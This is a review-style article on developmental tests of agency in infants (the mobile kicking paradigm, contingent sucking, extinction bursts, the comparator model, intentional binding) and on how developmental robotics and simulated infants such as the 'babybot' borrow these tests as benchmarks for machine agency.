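# Developmental Tests of Agency in Artificial Systems

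## What agency means, and what children show at which age

Developmental tests of agency are experiments psychologists devised to find out when children start to notice their own effects on the world, act for goals, and see that other people have goals too. Since the late 1990s, researchers in robotics, cognitive science and philosophy have borrowed these tests to ask whether a machine has any agency or only appears to.

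In one of the oldest of these experiments, an experimenter ties a ribbon from a three-month-old's ankle to a crib mobile so that kicking moves the mobile. Infants typically kick more over the next few minutes. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) describes a simulated infant that predicts the outcomes of its movements, explores, and has a preferred level of activity. It comes to favour the connected limb, which is the classic finding with real infants. The task may not even require prediction. Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius, in *From Movement to Action*, point to an earlier simulation of theirs in which a program with no representation of cause and effect still produced the rise in movement.

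Unlike such a program, the infant may want the mobile to move, and it may understand that its own kick moved the mobile or feel itself moving it. A count of kicks cannot show which of these, if any, is present in either the infant or the program. In *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, Kelso reports that one child doubled her activity during the experiment but gave no sign of discovering that she affected the mobile.

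### Agency, and the sense of it

Agency is the capacity to act on the world for one's own goals and to control what one does. Agency is genuine if the system actually has it, rather than observers reading it into the system, and authors differ on what this requires. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that people often call software an "agent" only because its behaviour resembles a human's. It also describes a weaker notion, minimal agency, which requires a system to be distinct from its surroundings, start some of its interactions with them, and have goals that guide what it does. According to the paper, it is still disputed whether software can ever move from minimal to full agency.

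The sense of agency is the registering or experience of oneself as the cause of an action and its effects. The standard account comes from *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (Gallagher, 2000), which distinguishes it from the sense of ownership, the sense of being the one who undergoes an experience. A woman reaching for a cup has both, but if someone shoves her from behind, she feels her own body lurch forward without feeling that she caused the movement. Body ownership is the registering or experience of a body or limb as one's own. Agency and ownership together make up what Gallagher calls the minimal self, which is what remains of a self without memory, plans and life story. The minimal self doesn't require language, so psychologists can look for it in infants.

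Gallagher also suggested a mechanism in which the sense of agency depends on the brain's prediction of a movement before any sensation comes back, and the sense of ownership depends on the returning sensations. This appeals to roboticists because an engineer can build both a predictor and a feedback loop.

De Haan and de Bruin (2010) criticized this split in *Reconstructing the minimal self*. After re-examining Gallagher's examples, they argued that the two senses modulate each other and mix in various ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers reject the minimal self altogether, though cognitive scientists use the notion widely. Writers who keep the terms also draw the line between them in different places. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* counts a flinch at a loud noise among the movements that a person senses herself to have originated, whereas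 Gallagher treats involuntary movement as the typical case of owning a movement without having authored it. Test designers have to choose between these definitions, because a robot that tags every turn of its own motors as self-caused would satisfy the broad one but fail Gallagher's if it could not distinguish a planned movement from a reflex.

### Three questions under one word

Researchers use "agency" when asking three different questions: whether a system acts for goals, whether it registers its actions as its own, and whether it can detect agency in others. Answering one does little to answer the others. A chess program acts for a goal, at least in a thin sense, but it doesn't need anything that marks a move as its own. A surveillance system might learn to distinguish people who are searching for something from people out for a stroll without having any goals itself.

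Children show similar gaps. By about four months, infants reach for things they see. Yet in one experiment summarised in *The Mechanisms Underlying the Human Minimal Self* (Hafner, Hommel and colleagues, 2022), seven-month-olds did not look ahead to the goal of another person's action. In *Infants in Control*, infants of six to ten months uncovered parts of a picture by looking at them, which let the researchers measure whether the infants exerted control. The researchers did not try to measure whether the infants felt in control, because they believed nobody can test how a non-verbal infant perceives a situation. If they are right, the same limit applies to a robot that cannot report anything.

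### From birth to five years

Half of the ages in the table below come from Rochat's *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (2003). The age for the mobile comes from Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius, the one for other people's goals from Hafner and colleagues, and the one for reflexes from *Intentional binding effect in children*. The age for means-end action comes from Jean Piaget's observations of his own children.

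| Age | What the child does | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Turns towards a touch on the cheek more often when the touch comes from another person than from the child's own hand | Registering actions or body as one's own |
| 2 months | Sucks differently on a pacifier when the pitch of a sound follows the pressure than when the pitch varies at random | Registering actions as one's own |
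| 3 to 4½ months | Kicks or waves more when the movement drives a mobile | Registering actions as one's own |
| About 8 months | Uses one action as a means to another, such as moving an obstacle to get a toy | Acting for goals |
| 11 to 18 months | Looks ahead to the goal of another person's action | Detecting agency in others |
| 18 months | Reaches for a mark on its own face after seeing it in a mirror | Recognising one's own body |
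| 4 to 5 years | Understands that another person can hold a false belief | Detecting agency in others |
| 5 years | Tells a voluntary leg movement from a knee-jerk reflex | Registering actions as one's own |

The ages depend heavily on the measure. The eleven-month-olds looked ahead to a goal only when the action had a conspicuous effect, while the eighteen-month-olds did so more generally. *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) traces the ability to explain actions by mental states back to infancy, years before children pass the usual spoken tests of false belief. Much of that evidence comes from measuring where and how long infants look, and Hafner and colleagues warn that such methods are under debate.

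The sense of agency doesn't emerge at a single age either. Newborns have it if responding differently to one's own touch is enough. *Intentional binding effect in children* cites studies in which only five-year-olds could report a mature experience of agency, and adds that volition matures late, along with the frontal areas of the brain.

Rochat sorts findings like these into five levels of self-awareness, above a level 0 at which an animal takes a mirror image for more of the surrounding world, as a bird does when it flies into the glass. At level 1 (differentiation), from birth, the infant's own body feels different from anything else it perceives. At level 2 (situation), from about two months, the infant also senses where its body is in relation to things and what it can do there. When Rochat's group put weights on infants' wrists, which made it harder to keep their balance, the infants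 reached less, although they could still move their arms easily. At level 3 (identification), at about eighteen months, the child recognizes the image in the mirror as "me". At level 4 (permanence), at around three years, the child begins to grasp that the person in an old recording is the same self. At level 5 (self-consciousness in the everyday sense), at four to five years, the child is aware of how it appears to others. Levels 1 and 2 are closest to the sense of agency. A machine could in principle reach level 3 by learning what it looks like, without any sense of doing anything.

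### Present at birth, or built

Rochat holds that infants have an implicit sense of themselves from the start. His main evidence is the rooting response, in which a newborn turns its head towards a touch on the cheek. He and a colleague found that day-old infants rooted almost three times as often when an experimenter's finger touched their cheek as when their own hand happened to brush it, according to *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019), a review of infant and robot studies. Rochat's explanation is that in self-touch the hand feels the cheek while the cheek feels the hand, and nothing else in the infant's world produces that pair of sensations. He concludes that infants do not begin in the "blooming, buzzing confusion" that William James ascribed to them.

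Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius use a stricter definition, in which a sense of agency requires a causal model, a representation of one's own movement as the cause of an effect. They tested for this by taking the effect away. Sixty-five infants aged three to four and a half months each saw a still picture of a mobile for two minutes. For the next three and a half minutes, moving one arm made the picture wiggle and a sound play, and then for two minutes moving the arm again had no effect. An infant with a causal model should be surprised when the effect stops. The researchers looked for two signs of surprise, a dip in the infant's brain signals called a mismatch negativity and an extinction burst, which is a brief rise in an action just after it stops producing its usual effect.

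As a group, the infants showed neither. Thirty-six completed enough of the session for the movement analysis, and 22 had usable brain recordings. When the researchers then divided the infants by the direction of the brain response, those with the dip showed a stronger extinction burst in the arm that had controlled the picture, relative to the other arm, than those without it. Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius conclude that only some infants of this age build the model, and that the sense of agency is just beginning to emerge.

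Twenty-two infants is a small sample to divide, and they were divided only after both predictions had failed for the whole group. There was an independent reason to divide them, because earlier work had found that infants change from a positive to a negative brain response between two and six months, so an average over all of them could cancel out a real effect. But this change also means that the two groups may have differed in how mature that response was, as well as in what they had understood. The match between the brain response and the particular arm is the best evidence in the study, and it is worth testing again with more infants.

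Much of this dispute is about what the words mean. Rochat's newborns distinguish a double touch from a single one, which is evidence that they sense their own body as distinct from other things. That is closer to ownership than to agency, because an infant would also feel a double touch if an experimenter lifted its hand to its cheek, even though the infant had done nothing. *What senses of agency can infants have?* (Zaadnoordijk, Hunnius and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed asking which senses of agency an infant can have at each stage, instead of when infants have "the" sense of agency, since the experience of acting and the experience of willing may require different representations.

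On that reading, the two findings are compatible. Newborns distinguish their own bodies from the rest of the world, but nobody has yet shown that they represent their actions as causes. Developing that later ability may require other people. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* describes the proposal that infants come to experience themselves as causes largely because their caregivers respond to what they do.

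### Childhood as a model for machines

Alan Turing suggested the approach in 1950 in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he called a child machine, and then educating it, instead of trying to simulate an adult mind directly. Turing hoped that a child's brain would turn out to contain little mechanism and many blank sheets, but Rochat's findings on newborns do not support this. He was writing about intelligence rather than agency, but his plan implies that one could check progress by seeing whether the machine does what a child does at each stage.

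Researchers took up the plan systematically only towards the end of the century, in the field now called developmental robotics. Its robots acquire skills in sequence, through their own exploration and through contact with people, whereas a conventional robot is programmed for a known task. Hafner and colleagues give the field two purposes: to make robots smarter and to test theories of child development. In a test of a theory, success shows that a mechanism is enough to produce a behaviour. Infants may still use a different mechanism, and the robot may lack whatever else the infant has.

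Most of these researchers claim only a functional self, meaning a mechanism that performs some of the functions a self performs for a child, such as telling one's own movements from other people's. Gallagher discusses an early case, a robot that Jun Tani described in 1998. The robot compared its predictions with its sensor readings, and when they stopped matching, it had to take its own state into account. Tani identified those episodes with a momentary self. Gallagher observes that creating a minimal self in a machine this way requires dropping the part of the philosophical definition that makes the self a conscious subject.

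Georgie and colleagues are wary of Tani's wording for a related reason. A robot makes no judgement about its own experience, so the only judgement is that of the experimenter who interprets its internal states. Yet their own review refers to enabling artificial agents to experience a self, and researchers still often move from interpreting a system's internal states to claiming that it experiences a self. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) takes a very small neural network through six developmental stages and measures its "agency gain", the improvement in its predictions from having information about its own action. This is a clear functional measure, but the paper then describes its results as mapping the boundary between systems that predict and systems that "know they are the ones predicting", which agency gain cannot establish.

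### The form of a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard task with a score. A benchmark based on an experiment on children has four parts: the capacity researchers want to detect, the task, the pass mark, and the inference from a pass to the capacity. In the mobile experiment, the capacity is the sense of agency, the task is to move a limb that may or may not drive the mobile, and the pass mark is moving the connected limb more. The inference is that only a system that represents its movement as the cause of the mobile's motion would move that limb more.

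The simulation without any representation of cause invalidates that inference but does not affect the other three parts. It is a baseline system, a machine built without the capacity being tested and given the same test. Its success counts against the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what it is said to measure. One remedy is to set a stricter pass mark. The simulated infant produced no extinction burst when its actions stopped having an effect, so a burst is better evidence than a rise. The drawback is that the infants in the study by Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius did not reach the stricter mark as a group either.

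Tests can also lack validity when used on humans. Georgie and colleagues describe a standard measure of body ownership, which is how far people misjudge the position of their own hand during the rubber hand illusion. In several studies, this distance did not correlate with how strongly the same people reported feeling the illusion. A robot that reproduces the misjudgement therefore matches humans on a measure whose meaning is uncertain even in humans.

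There is more reason to trust the mirror test in a child than in a machine. Rochat notes that children begin to recognise themselves in mirrors at about the age when they start to mark the difference between themselves and others in speech, which he takes as indirect support for the test. The child has not been trained for the test and is developing other abilities at the same time. An engineer usually knows in advance what counts as passing and may build a machine that does only that. However, as Georgie and colleagues stress, an experimenter can inspect the predictions and errors behind a robot's behaviour, which is impossible with an infant.

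## Noticing that one's own movements have effects

Rovee and Rovee introduced the mobile experiment in 1969, and Rovee-Collier's group later used it mainly to measure how long infants remember what they have learned. It is also appealing as a test of agency in both infants and machines, because it needs no language and could be run on almost any device with a moving part. However, it is hard to decide which changes in movement should count as evidence of agency.

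### The mobile experiment, phase by phase

In the baseline phase, the mobile hangs still while researchers record how much the infant moves spontaneously. In the connected phase, a ribbon or sensor makes the mobile respond to one limb. In the disconnected phase, the infant can still kick, but the mobile no longer moves. According to *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, researchers have treated two changes as signs of a sense of agency: a steady rise in movement during the connected phase and an extinction burst after disconnection.

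A rise in movement could just be excitement, since a moving mobile is fun to watch. Researchers therefore compare the connected limb with the other limbs, and infants who control the mobile with infants who see it move just as often regardless of what they do. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* reviews the results. From about two months, infants are more active when they control the mobile, but they reliably single out the connected limb only at five to six months. The paper cautions that recent studies have found these effects harder to obtain than the older literature suggests.

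Some researchers also count emotion as evidence. Rochat and Striano (2000), in *Perceived self in infancy*, describe an experiment in which two-month-olds could set off a music box by pulling a cord attached to one of their limbs. The infants smiled when the cord worked and tended to become angry when the experimenters secretly disconnected it. Rochat and Striano take such reactions as signs that infants sense their own effectiveness. The anger suggests that the infants noticed a loss, but an infant who merely liked the music would also be angry when it stopped.

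### Sucking to change a sound

In the mobile experiment, the infant either has an effect or doesn't. In *Emerging self‐exploration by 2‐month‐old infants*, Rochat and Striano (1999) varied how closely the effect matched the infant's effort. They gave newborns and two-month-olds a pacifier that played a sound whenever the infant pressed it hard enough. The pitch was proportional to the pressure in the analog condition and random in the non-analog condition.

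These details come from *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, in which Spisak, Benad and colleagues later simulated the study. Each session had six 90-second phases: a silent baseline, four phases that alternated between the two conditions, and a second silent baseline. A sound played when the pressure passed 0.1 psi (pounds per square inch). When the sounds began, the two-month-olds produced more strong sucks, above 0.3 psi, than they had in silence. In the analog condition, they pressed just hard enough to trigger a sound, between 0.1 and 0.125 psi, more often than in the other condition, and their presses above the threshold were weaker on average. The newborns showed none of these changes.

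Rochat and Striano counted the adjustment to the analog sounds as evidence that two-month-olds explore the consequences of their own actions. But the infants caused the sound in both conditions, because nothing played until they pressed past the threshold. An infant who responds differently to the two conditions has detected how pitch varies with pressure, which it could do without registering that it was making the sound. The newborns' failure also doesn't mean that they can't learn from the effects of sucking. Rochat and Striano cite experiments in which babies a few hours old learned to suck at particular pressures to hear their mother's voice.

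They also acknowledge that their related work on how infants perceive their own bodies may show only that infants can tell combinations of sensations apart, whether or not these have anything to do with the self. They reply that an infant's own movements always come with the feeling of moving, so infants could learn to treat self-produced events as a class. They add that this needs further research.

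### The babybot

The simulation with no representation of cause and effect dates from 2018, when Zaadnoordijk and three colleagues asked how little a system needs to behave like an infant in the connected phase. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* describes their "babybot", which has four limbs. The program can move each limb up or down between top, middle and bottom positions, or hold it still. When a movement sets off the mobile, the program becomes more likely to repeat that movement, which psychologists call operant conditioning. The program does not store or predict what an action will do.

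The babybot nevertheless came to move the connected limb more than the others, and its activity rose over time much as an infant's does. Such a rise alone is therefore not evidence of a sense of agency, though the babybot's behavior doesn't show that infants learn in the same way.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how such a rule works. Suppose that each limb moves with probability 0.20 in any given second. Every movement of the connected limb sets off the mobile and adds 0.01 to that limb's probability of moving. If the probability is currently *p*, the expected gain over the next second is 0.01 × *p*, so the expected rate grows by 1% a second:

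*p*(*t*) = 0.20 × 1.01^*t*

The connected limb's expected rate is about 0.36 after 60 seconds and 0.66 after 120 seconds. Over the full 120 seconds, it will move about 46 times on average, while each of the other limbs, still at 0.20, will move about 24 times. An observer would see a clear preference for the connected limb, although the program contains only four numbers, one for each limb's probability of moving.

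If the experimenter now disconnects the limb, its movements are no longer rewarded. The probability of moving it stays at 0.66 because this rule includes no forgetting. With forgetting, the probability would drift down. Neither version produces a burst of movement, because neither includes a prediction that the mobile will move, which its stillness could violate.

Zaadnoordijk and her colleagues therefore proposed the extinction burst, a sharp increase in movement just after disconnection, as better evidence. Rovee-Collier and colleagues had reported it in three-month-olds, but the babybot could not reproduce it. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, report the babybot designers' conclusion that a model of agentic behaviour would need additional mechanisms.

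The babybot is a very simple program, and its failure to produce a burst shows that its own rule is not enough, but does not settle which mechanisms can produce one. Many designs lie between a bare reinforcement rule and a full representation of cause and effect, and one of them might also produce a burst.

### Looking for a burst in infants

The EEG study by Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius, which found neither a mismatch response nor a burst in its infants as a group, followed up this proposal. The researchers compared the brain's response to a movement of the infant's own arm before the arm controlled the picture and after it no longer did. The picture stayed still both times, so the infants saw and heard the same thing. A difference in response would have to come from what they had learned in between, or from something else such as tiredness.

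The study also supports the babybot argument independently of the burst. Movement increased just as steeply during the connected phase in infants who later showed the mismatch response as in those who did not. On the researchers' reading, the increase therefore did not distinguish infants who had built a causal model from those who had not. The preference for the connected arm did differ between the two groups, even before disconnection, so it may be informative in infants, although a babybot can have it without any causal model. The brain data are limited, however, because the researchers accepted infants with as few as five usable movements in each of the two phases.

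*Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026) tried the same approach with infants' voices. Thirty infants aged five to six months faced a plush monkey that moved its head and repeated the sounds they made. An experimenter demonstrated the toy, hid behind a curtain for three minutes while it responded to the infant, and then switched it off for up to two and a half minutes. The infants vocalised more and more while the monkey was responding. After it was switched off, their vocalising rose and then fell on average, as it would in a burst, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

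The researchers left out a silent baseline because pilot tests suggested that including one would make more infants drop out. They also had no comparison group that heard the monkey at random moments, so some of the rise could have come from infants' growing interest in a new toy. The missing burst is hard to interpret too, because the researchers excluded 24 other infants whose fussing or crying cut the session short. If some of those infants were upset because the monkey had stopped responding, the researchers excluded the ones most likely to show a burst.

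Infants do show bursts of vocalising in a related experiment, in which an adult interacts with the infant and then suddenly goes silent and expressionless. At five to six months, infants' non-crying sounds rise and then fall, and the size of this burst is related to how caregivers respond to the infant in everyday interactions. Infants bring months of experience with people to that experiment, and three minutes with a toy monkey may be too little to build a comparable expectation. Still, in another study cited in the 2026 paper, seven-month-olds vocalised more when sounds and images they had just learned to trigger stopped.

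### Agency as coordination

Sloan and Kelso (2022), in *On the emergence of agency*, disagree with Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius about what researchers should look for. They define agency as action towards an end and see it emerging in a system made up of the infant, its brain and its surroundings. On this view, the evidence is in how the infant's movements and the mobile's become coordinated over time.

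One study recorded the movements of a mobile and the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months, 100 times a second. Between the baseline and the phase in which the infants controlled the mobile, an experimenter moved it independently of them. The infants' foot movement fell by 34% when the experimenter began moving the mobile, and stayed low during their first minute of control. In their most active minute of control, they moved nearly twice as much as in those two periods.

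The drop is a problem for the usual way of scoring the experiment, which requires foot activity to increase by 150% over the baseline with a still mobile. An infant who begins the connected phase subdued may fail this criterion despite a large increase during that phase. The babybot depends on the assumption that a moving mobile rewards kicking, and Sloan and Kelso also take the drop as evidence against this assumption. I find this less convincing, because an infant may freeze to look at something new and still find it rewarding to make the thing move again.

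To look for a moment of discovery, Sloan and Kelso examined when each infant's movement increased most sharply. One boy paused and then, about 90 seconds into the connected phase, suddenly became much more active. A girl's movement was still increasing slowly after six minutes. The usual criterion would have given both infants the same result.

They also argue that infants learn from their pauses. An infant that kicked without stopping could not rule out that something else was moving the mobile, but if the mobile stops when the infant lies still, the infant has evidence that its kicks were moving it. In an earlier model by Watson, Butko and Movellan, infants likewise act and then wait for a reaction. Nothing in the illustration's simple rule would produce these pauses.

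Sloan and Kelso describe the emergence of agency as a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system, like water freezing. The correlation between the connected foot and the mobile was 0.24 when the experimenter moved the mobile and 0.73 when the foot did. But the apparatus converted foot movements into rotation of the mobile, so the two would have been correlated even if the infant had kicked at random. The sudden increases within the connected phase are better evidence of discovery. Sloan and Kelso analysed only the boy's transition in detail, though. His fluctuations shrank beforehand, whereas fluctuations usually grow before a phase transition.

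The infants' peak rate of movement did not change significantly after disconnection. Sloan and Kelso suggest that the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to restore the connection. But the rule in the illustration has no expectations, and it also keeps its limb moving at the same rate after disconnection. A rate that stays high is therefore weaker evidence of expectation than one that rises.

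Kelso and Fuchs had already modelled the experiment without rewards, predictions or any representation of cause. Fujihira and Taga give the model's three equations, in which a dot marks a rate of change and two dots mark an acceleration:

ẍ + ẋ(γ + αx²) + x(ω₀² + δx²) = 0

ÿ + εẏ + Ω₀²y = cx

δ̇ = ay² − κδ

In the first equation, x is the movement of the limb, which swings back and forth on its own. In the second, y is the movement of the mobile, and c is the strength of its connection to the limb, which is zero when there is no ribbon. The third equation creates a feedback loop in which δ grows when the mobile moves, and a larger δ makes the limb swing faster, which moves the mobile more. The remaining symbols are constants that set properties such as damping and natural frequency.

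This loop takes the limb and the mobile from a weakly coupled state to a highly coordinated one, and the model reproduces the rise in infants' kicking. If c returns to zero, the mobile comes to rest and δ can then only decay, so the equations don't produce the burst seen in infants.

Kelso claims that this sudden amplification leads the infant to discover itself as a cause. The equations describe the amplification but include nothing that corresponds to the discovery. If the transition alone were used as a test of machine agency, any device with the right kind of positive feedback would pass.

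Fujihira and Taga also wanted the model to explain why infants sometimes move less. In an experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, three-month-olds moved their arms more when they controlled the mobile and less when someone else controlled it. Two-month-olds moved more in both cases. Fujihira and Taga added a variable that rises when the limb and the mobile move in step and falls when they move out of step. At one setting of the model, this variable always returns to the same resting value, and the simulated infant becomes more active in both cases, like a two-month-old. At another setting, the variable can settle at a positive value, which increases movement, or a negative value, which reduces it, as in a three-month-old.

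The researchers picked the two settings because they matched the infants' behaviour, so the model shows only that one internal change could account for the development, not that it does. It provides a more demanding basis for a machine test than the rise alone, because the system has to hold back when someone else is moving the mobile. It also involves comparing the system's own movement with what it senses, the central idea of the comparator model.

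### Two simulated infants that predict

Unlike the babybot, the simulated infants in two simulations from 2025 can make predictions. The simulation in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* uses a small neural network. Every simulated quarter-second, the network issues 600 "muscle commands", which together drive the four limbs, and predicts what the mobile will do. A table divides each limb's activity into ten ranges and gives each range an interest score. If the prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, the score for the range just tried jumps to 1; otherwise it falls by 0.1.

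The network learns by reducing the sum of three errors:

total error = error in predicting the mobile + distance from the most interesting activity + distance from the preferred level of activity

Reducing the first error improves the network's predictions, while reducing the second leads it to take actions whose results it still predicts badly. The network receives no reward for moving the mobile.

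The researchers ran 20 simulated infants in each of two versions of the experiment. In the binary version, the mobile switched fully on when the connected limb's activity crossed a threshold. In the proportional version, the mobile's response matched how active that limb was. The network came to favour the connected limb in both versions, but it took more than a minute, while real six-month-olds did so within the first minute. The network was also more active when it controlled the mobile than when the researchers replayed the same mobile movements regardless of what it did.

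When the researchers stopped the network from learning from its prediction errors, it could no longer single out the connected limb. They suggest that infants may need prediction too. But the babybot singles out the connected limb without predicting anything, so the result shows only that this network needs prediction.

After disconnection, the previously connected limb's average activity rose briefly in the proportional version but not in the binary version. Individual runs varied widely, and the researchers saw no clear evidence of a sudden increase in them. The design could produce a burst because the network still predicts that the mobile will move. When the mobile stays still, the prediction error makes that range of activity interesting again until the network learns to predict stillness.

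Spisak and colleagues simulated the pacifier study with two kinds of learning program. One adjusted itself to reduce its errors, and the other learned to maximise a reward. Both were built to predict sounds and limit effort, with an optional preference for novel sounds. The researchers varied seven factors, such as the amount of noise in the program's movements, to see which ones made the simulated infant adjust its sucking to the analog sounds. They chose memory, the number of past sounds the program receives as input, and gave simulated newborns a memory of one sound and simulated two-month-olds a memory of five.

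In the error-reducing program, 12 of the 20 simulated two-month-olds pressed just at the threshold significantly more often in the analog phases, compared with two of the 20 simulated newborns. The difference was smaller in the reward-based program, where nine two-month-olds and four newborns did so. The reward-based program's simulated newborns pressed more weakly in the analog phases, whereas in the original study only the two-month-olds did.

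Spisak and colleagues conclude that growing memory for actions and their effects best explains the change between birth and two months. I think the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between memory and the key result was only 0.18 in one program and 0.28 in the other. The simulated two-month-olds also preferred novelty, unlike the simulated newborns, and in the error-reducing program a longer memory meant a larger network. The memory held only sounds, not the actions that produced them.

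The reward-based program produced a clear extinction burst when the sounds stopped. Activity rose significantly in 17 of its 20 simulated two-month-olds, and the rise was about ten times as large as in the simulated newborns. This program had gone through the experiment ten times to make up for its slower learning, whereas a real infant goes through it once. In the error-reducing program, ten simulated two-month-olds showed a significant but much smaller rise, which Spisak and colleagues call no burst in one passage and a burst in another. Rochat and Striano had reported no burst in the real infants.

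Both simulations can produce a burst, but neither does so in every version. In the binary version of the mobile experiment, the network had learned to predict the mobile but still showed no burst on average, so a missing burst doesn't necessarily mean that nothing was learned. The infants who showed no burst may also have expected the effect to continue.

A burst is good evidence against a bare reinforcement rule like the babybot's, but weaker evidence of a sense of agency. Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius treat a burst accompanied by the mismatch response as a sign of a causal model. The simulated infants do predict what follows their movements, but they learn this from which events occur together. If some outside event regularly moved both the limb and the mobile, the same kind of learning could lead a network to expect the mobile to move whenever the limb did, even though the limb had not caused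 it to move. If any such prediction counts as a causal model, then having one does not show that a system registers itself as the cause.

The burst is also less useful for testing machines than for testing infants. Researchers look for it in infants because they can't directly check whether a three-month-old expects the mobile to move. In programs like these, they can read the prediction from the network's output, whether or not a burst follows.

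## Telling self-caused sensations from others

To discover that its kick moves a mobile, an infant has to separate the events it causes from those that would have happened anyway. Newborns already do something like this with touch. In the rooting study, they turned towards an experimenter's finger far more often than towards their own hand. Georgie and colleagues report that the study also included four-week-olds. Rooting is a reflex, so an infant can show this difference without deciding anything or knowing that the hand is its own.

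Rochat proposes that infants recognise the double touch of hand on cheek, which requires only incoming sensations. But the infant's brain might also use its command to the arm to expect the touch. The study can't separate these explanations because an infant that moves its own hand to its cheek has both cues. An experimenter could separate them by lifting the infant's hand to its cheek, which gives a double touch without a command. If infants then rooted as readily as they do to a stranger's finger, this would show that they rely on the command rather than the double touch.

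Some evidence suggests that humans can predict touch before birth. Georgie and colleagues cite studies in which foetuses, from 19 weeks, opened their mouths before their hands arrived. This means the mouth wasn't responding to the touch, but the two movements could be parts of one fixed pattern rather than a sign of prediction.

### The comparator model

The comparator model explains the sense of agency by prediction. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* illustrates the classical version with a person who wants to turn on a light:

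1. The person's goal triggers an inverse model, which works out the hand movement needed to press the switch. The brain sends this command to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command, called an efference copy, goes to a forward model.
3. The forward model predicts what the person will sense, such as the light coming on.
4. The brain compares this prediction with the sensations that arrive.
5. If they match, the person registers the light as their own doing. If they don't, the person attributes it to someone or something else.

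In a robot, a single rule can cover the last two steps:

attribute the sensation to oneself if |*s* − *f*(*x*, *a*)| < *θ*

Here *s* is the sensation received, *f* is the forward model, *x* is the robot's current state, *a* is its command, and *θ* is the largest error that still counts as a match.

The model began as an account of how the brain controls movement. *A match does not make a sense* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, 2019) traces it to two 1950 studies, one by Sperry and one by von Holst and Mittelstaedt. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that prediction is useful for control because a system that relied on feedback alone would be slow to respond to errors. Frith, Gallagher and others first used the same comparison around 2000 to explain why people feel that they are the ones acting.

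Much of the evidence comes from adults who perform an action while watching its effects on a screen. The more the experimenter distorts what they see, the more often they judge that something else produced it. In another experiment, participants found it much harder to recognise a hand on a screen as their own when someone else was moving their fingers, because they had no motor command from which to predict the movement.

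Infants seem to detect such matches too. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues describe studies in which infants as young as three months saw live video of their own legs next to a distorted version or another infant's legs, and looked longer at one display than the other. But an infant could do this by comparing the movement it sees with the movement it feels, without using a command to predict anything. As in the rooting study, the infants had both kinds of information.

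### Why self-produced touch feels weaker

Prediction also seems to affect how strong a sensation feels. Georgie and colleagues describe an experiment by Blakemore's group in which participants moved one robot with their left hand while a second robot reproduced the movement as a touch on their right hand. Participants rated the touch as more ticklish when the experimenters delayed it or altered its path. This suggests that the brain weakens a sensation that arrives when and where it expects, based on the command. Researchers call this sensory attenuation.

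The effect also occurs in vision. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, describe a study in which participants learned that pressing a key with the left or right hand produced a striped patch at a particular angle. They were later worse at detecting a faint patch if it was the one their action usually produced. There was no such difference when a sound predicted the patch instead. The prediction therefore had to come from the action, as the comparator model requires.

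However, attenuation may also depend on body ownership. Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020), in *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*, cite a study in which people came to feel that a fake hand was their own. Touches produced by the hand's movements then felt weaker, by about as much as self-produced touches do. A machine test that relied on attenuation would need to show that the system was not merely marking sensations as coming from its own body.

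### Actions and effects that seem closer in time

In 2002, Haggard and colleagues found that people perceive a voluntary key press and the tone it causes as closer together in time than they are, with the press seeming later and the tone earlier. These shifts did not occur when magnetic stimulation of the brain made participants press the key involuntarily. Haggard's group called the effect intentional binding, and many researchers have since used it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. It looks well suited to children because they only have to judge when something happened, not whether they felt in control.

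*Intentional binding effect in children* (2014) tested 20 young adults and 18 children aged about ten. They watched a stream of letters that changed every 150 milliseconds and reported which letter was showing when they pressed a key or heard a tone. The tone always came 250 milliseconds after the first event. The researchers calculated how far each judgement had shifted from a baseline in which the event occurred alone, and used the shifts to estimate the perceived interval:

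| What came before the tone | Perceived interval, adults | Perceived interval, children |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary key press | 99 ms | 169 ms |
| A device moving the participant's finger | 209 ms | 210 ms |
| A different tone | 263 ms | 208 ms |

The adults' interval was much shorter after a voluntary press. The children's was somewhat shorter, but the difference from the other two conditions was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that binding develops gradually as the brain's frontal areas mature. They acknowledge that the children may have struggled to ignore the first event while judging the second, and that a stream of letters may be a poor way to test children's timing. With 18 children and large differences between them, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

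*The developmental profile of temporal binding* (Lorimer, McCormack and colleagues, 2020) reports a different result from an easier task. Children aged six to ten and adults learned to match short intervals to segments of a circle that filled up over time. They then judged the delay before a rocket launched on a screen. Sometimes their own button press caused the launch, and sometimes a flash and a beep only signalled that it was coming. All age groups judged the delay as shorter when they had caused the launch, and the size of the effect did not change with age. The younger children were worse at telling the delays apart, so the task could detect age differences in timing.

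In a second experiment, the experimenter pressed the button on some trials. The odds of giving a longer estimate were 31% lower when participants pressed the button, and 13% lower when they watched the experimenter press it, than with the flash and beep. Binding was therefore stronger for participants' own actions, but it also occurred when they watched the experimenter. Lorimer and colleagues also cite a study in which four- to eleven-year-olds showed about the same amount of binding whether they or a mechanical lever pressed the button.

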